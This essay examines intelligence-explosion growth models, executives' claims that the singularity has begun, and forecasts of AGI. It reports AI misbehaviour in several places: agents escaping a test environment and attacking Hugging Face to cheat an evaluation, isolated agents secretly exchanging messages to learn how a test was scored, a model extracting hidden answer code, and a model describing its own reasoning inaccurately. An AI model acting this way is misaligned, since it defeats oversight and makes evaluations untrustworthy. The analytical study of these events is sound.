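Ord shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date, although this cannot happen in the equation with a fixed power r. If dA/dt equals A multiplied by its own logarithm, the number of digits in A grows exponentially. A therefore overtakes every exponential curve but is still finite at any given date. Kurzweil once argued that this equation was more plausible than those that reach infinity, because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

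Such cases are rare among equations of this kind, but they become normal once we account for the fact that AI improves in steps. Somebody has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of generations can fit into any finite period. Each generation adds a finite amount, so the total is also finite.

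Suppose that each generation takes two years and squares the ability of the one before, starting from 10. Ability reaches 100 after two years and 10,000 after four. After twenty years it has more than a thousand digits but is still finite. Now suppose that the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, and that each adds only 1 to ability. Infinitely many generations fit into four years, so ability becomes infinite in that time even though each step is small.

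Ord's general result is that growth reaches infinity only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. A generation time that approaches zero is not enough. If generations take one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit, but takes more than 12,000 generations to pass ten years.

The example also shows that an infinity in the curve can matter little in practice. One second before the end of the four years, the system whose generations halve in length has completed 26 generations and has an ability of 36. The system with two-year generations has had an ability of 100 since the end of the second year. Anyone worried about a rapid takeoff should care more about how far ability rises in the next few years than about whether the curve reaches infinity.

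### What limits the generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops in AI research are already short. An AI can rewrite its instructions and tools in seconds, but it will soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stays the same. Training a new model takes months, and Chan and colleagues put the longest current runs at three months or more. Developing a new way to make chips can take decades.

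Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes a similar point about experiments. In his simulations, a more intelligent system is better at choosing which idea to test, but its tests take just as long. A system that always chose the best available idea needed about 9 units of time to finish when a test took 1 unit, and 902 when a test took 100. This result follows largely from the assumption that intelligence cannot shorten a test, but a clever experimenter might find a quicker test or run many at once. Luuk accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital work, which includes much of AI research.

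If there is a minimum generation time, and each generation improves on the last by the same percentage, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases. At first humans do the research and progress is exponential. As AI takes over, the generations become shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once generations reach the minimum time, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, growth levels off as the system approaches some limit. Even without the middle phase, AI that made research ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress every year, which Ord considers dangerous enough.

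Li and colleagues reached the same conclusion about infinity with a different model, in which each improvement helps with research only after a fixed delay. Any delay, even one day, removes the infinity, provided that no other part of the feedback is instant. Growth is still very fast. With a three-month delay and the figures of Chan and colleagues, the number of digits in A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so software that was a million times better than at the start would be a trillion times better about half a year later.

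In their model, a company can also move some of its AI researchers to other work, such as safety. Moving a constant share only postpones infinity. If half of them always worked on something else, infinity would come after about 44 months instead of 16.65. To turn the explosion into exponential growth, the share would have to rise with ability, to 47 percent when the software is ten times better and 85 percent when it is a thousand times better. Even then, safety research may not keep up. In one example there is no explosion and almost everybody ends up working on oversight, but oversight keeps falling further behind.

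### How uncertain the date is

The equation gives a single date because it treats progress as perfectly smooth. Li and colleagues replace it with separate improvements that arrive at random, more often as ability rises. This changes the date of the explosion but not whether it happens. How much the date varies depends on the size of the improvements:

| Each improvement raises ability by | Average time to infinity | Range that contains 90 percent of cases |
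|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months |
| 10 percent | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months |
| 100 percent | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| 900 percent | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months |

As the date gets closer, the uncertainty about it shrinks in absolute terms but stays just as large in proportion to the time that remains. If each improvement doubles ability and the next one is due in a month on average, ability will most likely become infinite in two to seven months. If the next one is due in a day on average, the likely range is two to seven days.

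All this assumes that the exponent is known. When Li and colleagues let the ratio λ/β vary over one of the ranges that Chan and colleagues report, an explosion happened in 74 percent of cases. Half of these reached infinity within about 17 months, but 15 percent took more than five years and 7 percent more than ten. If the exponent is barely above 1, an explosion is certain but may take centuries. The average wait is therefore infinite, although the typical wait is short.

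They also asked how soon an observer could tell an explosion from steady growth with an error rate of 5 percent. Their observer is better informed than any real one, because it sees every improvement as it happens and knows their initial rate. If improvements are small, the observer needs to see 130 of them, which takes six to seven months and leaves about ten months. If each improvement doubles ability, it needs to see nine, and on average less than two months remain.

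A real observer sees research output that may be unsound. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI, and three of them had to be taken down a day later because of a sign error. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can prove whether growth is heading for infinity, because that depends on how the curve continues. Monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30 would be alarming, but a curve that continued in this way would never become infinite.

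The choice of measure also matters. METR's time horizon, on which *AI 2027* based part of its timelines, could become infinite simply because an AI stopped making mistakes on the kind of task METR uses. That AI would be very useful, but it might still learn slowly or lack original ideas.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. The pace of research may rise much less than this share. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only a third faster. Doubling the pace this way would require AI to do half the work instantly.

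Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace. METR estimated in November that the company was progressing at about twice its earlier rate, but the estimate was too uncertain to contradict Anthropic's report. Neither result shows that the feedback loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic was also adding chips and staff.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, defines the relevant threshold as the point at which AI can keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. Chan and colleagues, who cite this analysis, write that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold but are probably approaching it with newer systems.

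There is less evidence on whether AI can do research without human guidance. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few for a general conclusion. By contrast, Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated an idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review, though only at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower. Together these cases suggest that AI now has more difficulty judging which results are worth having than carrying out the research.

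### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion would require ability to grow at an accelerating rate for a long time. He considered this a surprising claim that nobody had supported with strong enough evidence, and he gave several reasons to expect growth to slow down.

One objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In computer chips, for example, keeping up the usual rate of progress took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Defenders of the explosion can answer that their equation already includes this effect as β. The effect prevents an explosion only if it outweighs growth in the workforce, and the number of AI researchers could grow much faster than the number of chip engineers ever did. Ho and Whitfill's estimates leave open whether it would grow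 fast enough.

Thorstad also pointed out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, in chess for instance. Ord's discussion of chess ratings weakens this argument. A gain of 400 points on the usual Elo scale multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially. There is no more reason to treat one scale as the true measure of intelligence than the other, which also makes it harder to show that intelligence is exploding.

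He also gives physical limits as a reason, and everybody agrees that growth must stop somewhere. Chan and colleagues say their ratio must eventually fall below 1. But a distant limit would not prevent a rapid takeoff. With their figures, software would become a thousand times better in less than 18 months, so a ceiling at that level would make little difference to the first year and a half. A ceiling at ten times the starting level would matter a great deal, and no measurement rules it out.

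His objection from bottlenecks is probably the most serious. If AI speeds up most research tasks but not all, the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Chan and colleagues list computing power for experiments among the possible bottlenecks. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the available data suggest that a company cannot achieve an intelligence explosion through software alone. Nobody knows whether they have to. Small experiments sometimes predict the behaviour of large models well, and better methods might make them more reliable.

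### A later estimate

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, built the bottleneck of unautomated tasks into the model. Most earlier models treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. In Tadepalli's example, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work AI does per chip on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform.

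An intelligence explosion needs improvements in both capability and efficiency. With the figure Tadepalli uses for how well one research task can substitute for another, AI that could do half of all tasks would raise research output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited copies, because humans would still have to do the other half. If capability improved but efficiency did not, a fixed number of chips would have to cover more and more tasks, leaving too little AI labour for each.

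Tadepalli estimated how many times capability and efficiency each double when a company doubles its total research effort. An explosion requires both figures to exceed 1. His estimates were 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he drew values at random from the ranges for all his inputs, an explosion occurred in 49 percent of cases.

This estimate does not assume that AI already does all the research, which is an advantage over Chan and colleagues' calculation. But it leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, so it tests only whether AI labour can replace human labour. It also measures capability with METR's time horizons, which Ord and the *AI 2027* team have both questioned.

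Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulated cases, and its rate of progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

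## Company heads who say the singularity has begun

Between early 2025 and the summer of 2026, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the singularity had begun, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that it was close. Good and Vinge had told the same story, but about the future. The company heads made their claims even though, as Ord points out, no limited stretch of data can prove that growth is heading for infinity.

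### Altman's smooth curve

In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay posted in June, Altman (2025) wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He thought digital superintelligence was close, and so far less weird than one would expect. He did not define the singularity, but the rest of the essay makes his meaning fairly clear. Existing tools help researchers build better ones, and each new ability amazes people briefly before they take it for granted. He predicted that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes, but intelligence and energy will be abundant.

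This combines two of Yudkowsky's three ideas, accelerating change and the first stage of an intelligence explosion. Altman called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and conceded that it falls short of a system that updates its own code without help. The phrase "event horizon" belongs to the third idea, the limit to prediction, yet Altman made several predictions. He expected systems with novel insights in 2026, possibly robots that do tasks in the real world in 2027, and eventually intelligence that costs little more than the electricity it uses. He seems to have meant only that there is no way back, and he gave no argument for that.

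His evidence was thin. He wrote that scientists reported being two or three times as productive with AI, but he named none of them. The programmers in METR's trial misjudged how AI affected their speed, so such reports deserve little weight. He also pointed to ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, which shows the product is useful but not that a takeoff has started.

Altman reassured his readers that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, concluded from the same fact that feeling we are at a turning point is no evidence that we are. This counts against Altman's claim as well as Kurzweil's "knee", because if progress follows one smooth exponential, "the takeoff has started" was as true in 1985 as in 2025.

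On 25 July 2026 Altman went further, saying on the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasted this gradual singularity, which begins while people are still in control, with Kurzweil's unmistakable break. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, Altman still saw no single tipping point, but he also called this a decisive period in which "the curve can go one way or another", which is hard to reconcile with a smooth curve. The same article says he predicted that working robots would be commonplace by 2027, but he had written only that 2027 "may see" them arrive.

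Journalists supplied much of the evidence for the new claim. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require an AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. These models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

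### Musk and Hassabis

Musk's announcements have varied in confidence. In early 2025 he posted, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." According to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk's big warning on the AI 'singularity'*, he meant the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. In January 2026 he said on a podcast that people had entered the singularity, which he called "a point of no return". LaPresse (2026) reported that he cited exponential growth driven by better algorithms, chips and data. On 31 January he was more cautious, writing, "Just the very early stages of the singularity." By late July he was certain again. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes him as writing, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity."

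The January post was a reaction to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Fortune (2026) described bots that discussed how to automate Android phones, one that complained about its human, and one that claimed to have a sister. Language models learn from vast numbers of forum posts, so their ability to write more of them is not very surprising. Musk added that humanity uses much less than a billionth of the sun's power. The share is about one part in twenty trillion. By this measure, almost all of a singularity would still lie ahead, and it would end with something like the computing shells in *Accelerando*.

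In July Musk had better evidence, because AI systems had broken into outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics. But "superhuman at many things" is a weaker condition than the one he set in 2025, since a pocket calculator is already superhuman at arithmetic.

Hassabis closed Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026 by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." A few hours later he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in". Taken literally, that definition makes it true that the singularity has begun. He probably meant the gradual approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task. As evidence he said that agents and automatic coding were starting to work and that AI was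 speeding up some areas of science and mathematics. Those are real advances, and by "foothills" he claims only that something larger lies ahead. In June he repeated the image at an event hosted by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), and said that people would recognize the foothills ten years from now.

### A founder's short story

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes a short story for each issue of his newsletter. *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) includes "As I Lay Dreaming", his attempt to imagine a good singularity, and a lecture he gave at Oxford on 20 May.

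A father takes his dying daughter to a clinic where doctors can put her to sleep but do not yet know how to wake her. Her parents grow older and raise her brother. Meanwhile "the uplift" transforms the world, and machines learn to revive mice, monkeys, pigs and finally people. One of the "overminds" then sends the parents a treatment plan and asks for their consent. They agree. When they enter the hospital room, their daughter laughs at how old they look.

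The machines stay and help people, and unlike Prime Intellect, they ask first. The story ends without ascension or absorption. Like Lem, Clark keeps his superhuman mind out of view, and readers meet it only through a letter. He does not explain why it is kind. The family escapes the worst of the change because "no wars visited the part of the world where they lived", which implies that there were wars elsewhere and that a family there would have had a different story.

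Clark was less comforting in the lecture. He said that one could construct plausible scenarios in which AI kills everybody, and that a coordinated slowdown would probably be good if it were possible. He predicted that AI systems would be able to design their own successors without help by December 2028. Unlike the story, this prediction can turn out wrong, but the story conveys why somebody who knows the dangers might still want to build the machines.

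### The replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, complained that none of the company heads had defined "singularity", so he tried several definitions himself in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He argued that there is no age of abundance, that people have not merged with machines, and that companies that replaced staff with AI are quietly hiring again. He added that technology is not beyond control, because "we can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to".

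The labour market is a poor guide to an intelligence explosion, because a company may rehire staff while AI research accelerates in a laboratory elsewhere. Marcus had a stronger argument in Good's definition, which requires a machine to surpass people in every intellectual activity. He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage have a bet on ten demanding tasks, such as writing an Oscar-quality screenplay and making a Nobel-quality discovery. By Marcus's count, AI could do at most two of them. Marcus has a stake in the bet, but a machine that fails at even one of the tasks does not meet Good's standard.

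The business scholars Riemer and Peter (2026) raised two objections in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. The first is that a language model cannot improve itself, because training fixes its weights and it learns nothing while running. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards. This is true of the model but does not rule out recursive self-improvement, since a model with fixed weights can still help build its successor. Riemer and Peter acknowledged that AI already contributes to training data and code, but stressed that people start and direct the process.

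They also object that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. AI drafts contracts better than almost anyone but fails at things any child can do, so they think it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a high test score as a place on a universal scale, and it also undermines Chalmers's comparison with the mouse. But Good's definition does not depend on such a scale. A runner who beats another at every distance is the better runner, even if nobody can say how to weigh sprints against marathons. Present AI does not beat people at everything, but the lack of a single scale does not show that it never will. An intelligence explosion requires even less, since a machine that was superb at AI research and poor at everything else might be enough to start one.

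According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up". Yet a Fortune headline in September read "AGI is here", and Roytburg (2026) attributed the claim to Huang. The two statements are compatible, because human-level AI might not lead to anything further. But Huang would then need to explain why Good's argument fails, and calling the singularity "made up" doesn't explain that.

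The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom The Week also quotes, doubted that people would know when they had crossed into the singularity. Someone who falls into a large black hole crosses the event horizon without noticing, though they are then cut off forever from the rest of the universe. The horizon's position depends on future events, including what else will fall in, so no local measurement can locate it. If the singularity is like this, Marcus cannot refute Altman by pointing out that life looks normal, nor can Altman use this as support, because life would look just as normal if the horizon were decades away or did not exist. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He compared working with present AI to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day in the job.

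### Who profits

Most of these people have money or reputation at stake. When Musk announced the singularity in January, xAI had just closed a $20 billion funding round. Electrek (2026) noted that Tesla's sales were falling and that Musk had earlier predicted AGI for 2025, then for 2026. Hassabis was speaking at a product launch. OpenAI was preparing to go public when Altman spoke, according to Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage*. In the same interview, he called some rival companies' visions "quite terrifying" and presented the choice as liberty or "AI authoritarianism". If the singularity has begun, it matters a great deal which company people trust with it, so his announcement was also an argument for OpenAI.

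The sceptics have interests too. Huang sells the chips, and public fear could lead to laws that restrict his customers. In July he called predictions of mass unemployment and human extinction absurd, and TechCentral.ie's *Jensen Huang calls fear of mass job losses due to AI ‘absurd’* (2026) mentions critics who suspect that his position explains his optimism. But excitement about AI also sells chips, so his interests do not all favour scepticism. Marcus has a bet to win and a reputation built on doubting such claims. The page with Riemer and Peter's article also advertises the University of Sydney's custom training courses for organizations. These interests are a reason to give little weight to anyone's unsupported assurances, but they do not make an argument wrong.

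### Are present systems already beyond understanding?

If people had really passed a limit to understanding, there should be evidence of it in present AI systems. These systems can be tested against each of the four ways a machine may escape human understanding.

#### Speed

AI agents already act too fast for people to intervene in time. The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Marcus is right that people can switch the machines off, but they first have to know there is a reason to do so.

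Investigators were able to reconstruct the attack and understand it quite well, but too late. In August METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It concluded that their main motive seemed to be to find out how the test was scored. The agents' speed also left investigators with a large volume of material. At one minute per item, one person would need about 29 working weeks to read it all.

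#### Volume

OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts of October 2026 are a harder case. A specialist who spent two weeks checking each one would need about 28 years to finish. But OpenAI supplied many of them with proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a small program checks every step. For those, a mathematician needs to read only the theorem and its definitions.

This helps a great deal but leaves some work for people. The checker would reject a proof with a wrong sign in one of its steps, but it would accept a correct proof of a theorem that somebody had stated with the wrong sign. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and three manuscripts were taken down almost at once. People also have to decide, without the checker's help, which results are worth knowing.

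Clark described how Anthropic's staff had moved into a "verification layer", checking a growing mass of code and documents written by the company's model Claude. In one experiment, a single person set the initial directions for nine AI research agents. This volume of work is harder to manage than mathematics because most of it does not come with a proof. Checking each line of a strategy paper, for example, cannot establish whether the paper is any good.

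#### Internals

Engineers can now read small parts of what happens inside a model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, which it does without seeing the page. They found that the model represents the number of characters in the current line as a position along a curve in a space of several dimensions. It compares this position with the line's width to estimate how much room remains, then checks whether the next word will fit.

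That explanation is satisfying, but it covers a skill any typist has, in a model that was by then a year old. Another Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced how the same model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the sum, it instead described carrying the 1, the method taught in schools. They wrote that their tools gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

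A model's own account of its reasoning is therefore not a reliable substitute for examining its internal workings. OpenAI reports that its newest model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Researchers have not yet interpreted most of what happens inside current systems, but Gurnee's work shows that they can interpret at least some of it.

#### Thoughts closed to humans

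Nobody has shown that a current system can produce an idea that no human could ever understand. The best evidence from a narrow field suggests otherwise. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues, including Hassabis, searched the chess program AlphaZero for ideas missing from human games. They reported that four grandmasters who studied examples of these ideas became better at finding the program's moves. The study covered only four players and one game, but it showed that people could learn some of AlphaZero's ideas even though the program was far stronger than any of them.

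The manuscripts may eventually provide a better test, if people can verify a proof but still not see why its theorem is true. Mathematicians have been in this position since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map on a plane, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. People understand the method, but still nobody has found a short explanation that makes the cases unnecessary. If mathematicians study one of the new proofs for decades and cannot say why the theorem holds, the explanation may involve an idea too complex for a human mind, or there may be no short explanation for either humans or machines to find.

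## What the cases share, and how the stories differ from forecasts

The table compares the main cases. Novelists and film-makers don't claim that their stories will happen, so for fiction the last column gives what would count against the plot's premise.

| Case | Trigger | Why people fail to understand | Fate of the AI | Fate of humans | Date given | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
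| *Golem XIV* | A machine rebuilds itself in secret | Speed; thoughts closed to humans | Falls silent, perhaps ascends | Left behind | 2020s to 2040s | Minds that improve smoothly, without Lem's gaps |
| *Neuromancer* | Humans help two AIs unite | The AI tells them little | Becomes the whole network | Life goes on | None | A ban on self-improvement that holds |
| *Her* | Operating systems upgrade themselves | Speed; feelings without words | Leaves matter behind | Left behind, unharmed | None | Hard to say, as Jonze gives no mechanism |
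| "The Last Question" | Computers design their successors | Unknown construction | Outlives the universe and starts another | Fuse with the computer | 2061, then ten trillion years | Nothing, while the computer still lacks data |
| *Prime Intellect* | New physics and the First Law | Unreadable internals, though its aims are clear | Controls all matter | Become records without being asked | None | A powerful machine that obeys such a law and leaves people alone |
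| Moravec | Competition for matter | Speed; alien form | Spreads through space | Turn into AIs or lose out | None for the end state | A power that stops the competition |
| *Accelerando* | The same competition | An economy closed to unaltered minds | Dismantles the planets | Most die, some flee | 2070s | Unaltered people who prosper beside such minds |
| Dyson | A cooling universe | None | Thinks forever, ever more slowly | Move into new bodies | None | Dark energy that stays constant |
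| Tipler | A collapsing universe | Speed | Has infinitely many thoughts | Return as simulations | End of the universe | An expansion that never reverses |
| Kurzweil | Accelerating technology | Speed, for the unenhanced | Merges with people | Merge by choice | 2029 and 2045 | Hardware that falls behind his curve, as it has |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | AI automates AI research | Unreadable internals, volume, deceit | Takes over the Earth | Nearly all die | 2027 to 2035 | No superhuman coder by the end of 2027 |
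| Growth models | AI does all AI research | Outside the model | Improves up to some limit | Outside the model | About 17 months after the trigger, on one set of figures | Doublings that get longer after the trigger |
| Company heads | AI helps with AI research | None shown | Unspecified | Abundance, in Altman's version | Already begun | Nothing agreed, as they fixed no test |

### A common sequence

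Many of the cases go through the same four stages: machine ability passes a threshold, progress speeds up, people stop understanding the machines, and the machines or the people change into something else. Golem and the AIs in the race ending of *AI 2027* go through all four.

The stages are less closely connected than the stories suggest. Dyson's minds change form while they slow down. Asimov's computers need a million years or more for each generation, so they reach the last stage without speeding up much. Engineers already fail to understand the internals of ordinary neural networks, which have passed no threshold. Storytellers have good reason to join the stages, because each then seems to cause the next, but a reader can accept one stage and doubt the others.

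The growth models cover only the threshold and the speed-up, which are the stages people can measure best at present. Most of the company heads' evidence also concerns these stages. There is no evidence yet for the change of form, which is the part of the stories that most people remember.

### Who goes along, and who agreed to it

Golem, Samantha and Gibson's merged mind leave humans behind. In Asimov, Williams, Tipler and Kurzweil, people, or at least copies of them, go with the machines. Clark's overminds stay on Earth and practise medicine.

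The cases also differ in whether people consent to the change. Kurzweil's people add implants by choice, while Prime Intellect converts everybody at once. Moravec's migrants are harder to classify. They sell their human parts one by one to pay for memory and processing time, and although nobody forces them to, a migrant who wanted to stay human would have gone broke. Kurzweil's future could turn out the same way if unenhanced people could no longer earn a living, though he expects the enhanced to look after them.

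Whether the result is good depends largely on what the author thinks has survived. Even someone who knew every event in "The Last Question" and in Williams's novel would need a view about personal identity to say which ended better. Better measurements of AI will therefore not settle that part of the dispute.

### What makes a forecast

A technical forecast makes a much narrower claim than any of these stories. It defines an event clearly enough that people who disagree about AI could still agree on whether it has happened. It gives a date, a probability or both, and a method that others can check for mistakes, and somebody has to score it afterwards against what happened.

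The Brier score for a probability forecast is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event an 80 percent chance gets 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. One result is little evidence of skill, since an event with an 80 percent chance should fail to happen one time in five. A singularity would presumably happen only once, so forecasters have to build their record on smaller questions, such as test scores and company revenues.

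Claims about human-level AI often fail because people haven't agreed on a definition. OpenAI launched a model called GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, who thought people might look back and place the creation of AGI "about this time". On ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, the model scored 99.9 percent with one set of supporting software and 62.7 percent with the test's neutral software. The organizers said even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Without an agreed definition, people can accept these scores and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

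A claim without a date is difficult to refute. Fisher and Severini distinguish "strong" believers in an AI transformation, such as Vinge, who consider it inevitable, from "weak" believers, such as Nick Bostrom, who consider it probable. Bostrom says it depends on whether present trends continue and whether superintelligence is technically possible, and critics can at least examine these two conditions separately.

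A definite forecast can also be publicly shown to be wrong. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was well above that. A similar estimate could not contradict someone who had said only that the singularity was near.

### METR's task lengths

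METR's time horizon is a measurement, and it becomes a forecast only when somebody extends the trend to a future date. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. An AI attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. METR fits a curve showing how the AI's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer, then finds the task length at which that chance is 50 or 80 percent.

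A horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take people two hours, which the AI usually finishes much sooner. The even chance of success is an average across such tasks, and the AI's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

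*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR also fitted a straight line and a hyperbola like von Foerster's to the data from 2019 to March 2025, but an exponential fitted much better. That is mild evidence against an explosion already under way in early 2025, but it has little bearing on what happens once AI does most of the research.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, are self-contained, and can be scored by a computer. METR likens the people it times to new hires or freelancers, because someone who knew the project well would often be faster. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

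Cheating is a newer problem. METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected such attempts more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such a run as a success raises the horizon, even though the model has not done the work.

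In November 2026 METR published new results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI running its own research would need this kind of judgement, so the length of the coding tasks it can complete is an incomplete guide to when it could do so.

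### Metaculus and the expert panel

Metaculus is a forecasting website that anyone can join. In October 2026 its median date for the first "weakly general" AI was September 2027, and the middle half of the probability ran from September 2026, already past, to November 2029. According to The Decoder, the criteria include a single system being able to answer the mathematics questions of an American college entrance exam from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

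The median forecast for a fully general system was November 2030, with a middle range from March 2028 to October 2036. The first of the criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised* is passing a two-hour Turing test, in which the judges ask difficult questions and may send pictures and sound.

These medians can move a long way. The Decoder once reported a median of January 2026 for weakly general AI, down from October 2042 about a year earlier. Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, but a shift of almost seventeen years in about one year suggests that the 2042 forecast rested on little evidence. The Metaculus forecast for a general system has been steadier. In early 2025 it was April 2030, and in October 2026 the forecast date was only seven months later.

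The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used a stricter definition of AGI. The system must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance of a date before 2039 and a 25 percent chance of one after 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions, also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

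The 2050 date is easy to misreport because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. Including the 20 percent chance that it does not, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40 percent by the experts' figures, and it reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. Much of the gap between the panel and Metaculus probably comes from their definitions of AGI, since a machine that could fool a judge for two hours might still be worse at accounting than most accountants.

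The panel's members are also predicting what the panel will later conclude, which can differ from what they themselves expect to happen. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier report after critics, including titotal, found an error involving a question framed this way.

Some of the panel's shorter forecasts already look too slow. The median expert expected the best 80 percent time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. The same experts did not expect the horizon to reach eight hours until 2030. If it doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours in less than six months and a working year in mid-2029, the same date the early 2025 figures gave. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach a working year in late 2031. These dates apply only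 to software tasks that a computer can mark, and AGI as the panel defines it has to do far more.

### Past the threshold

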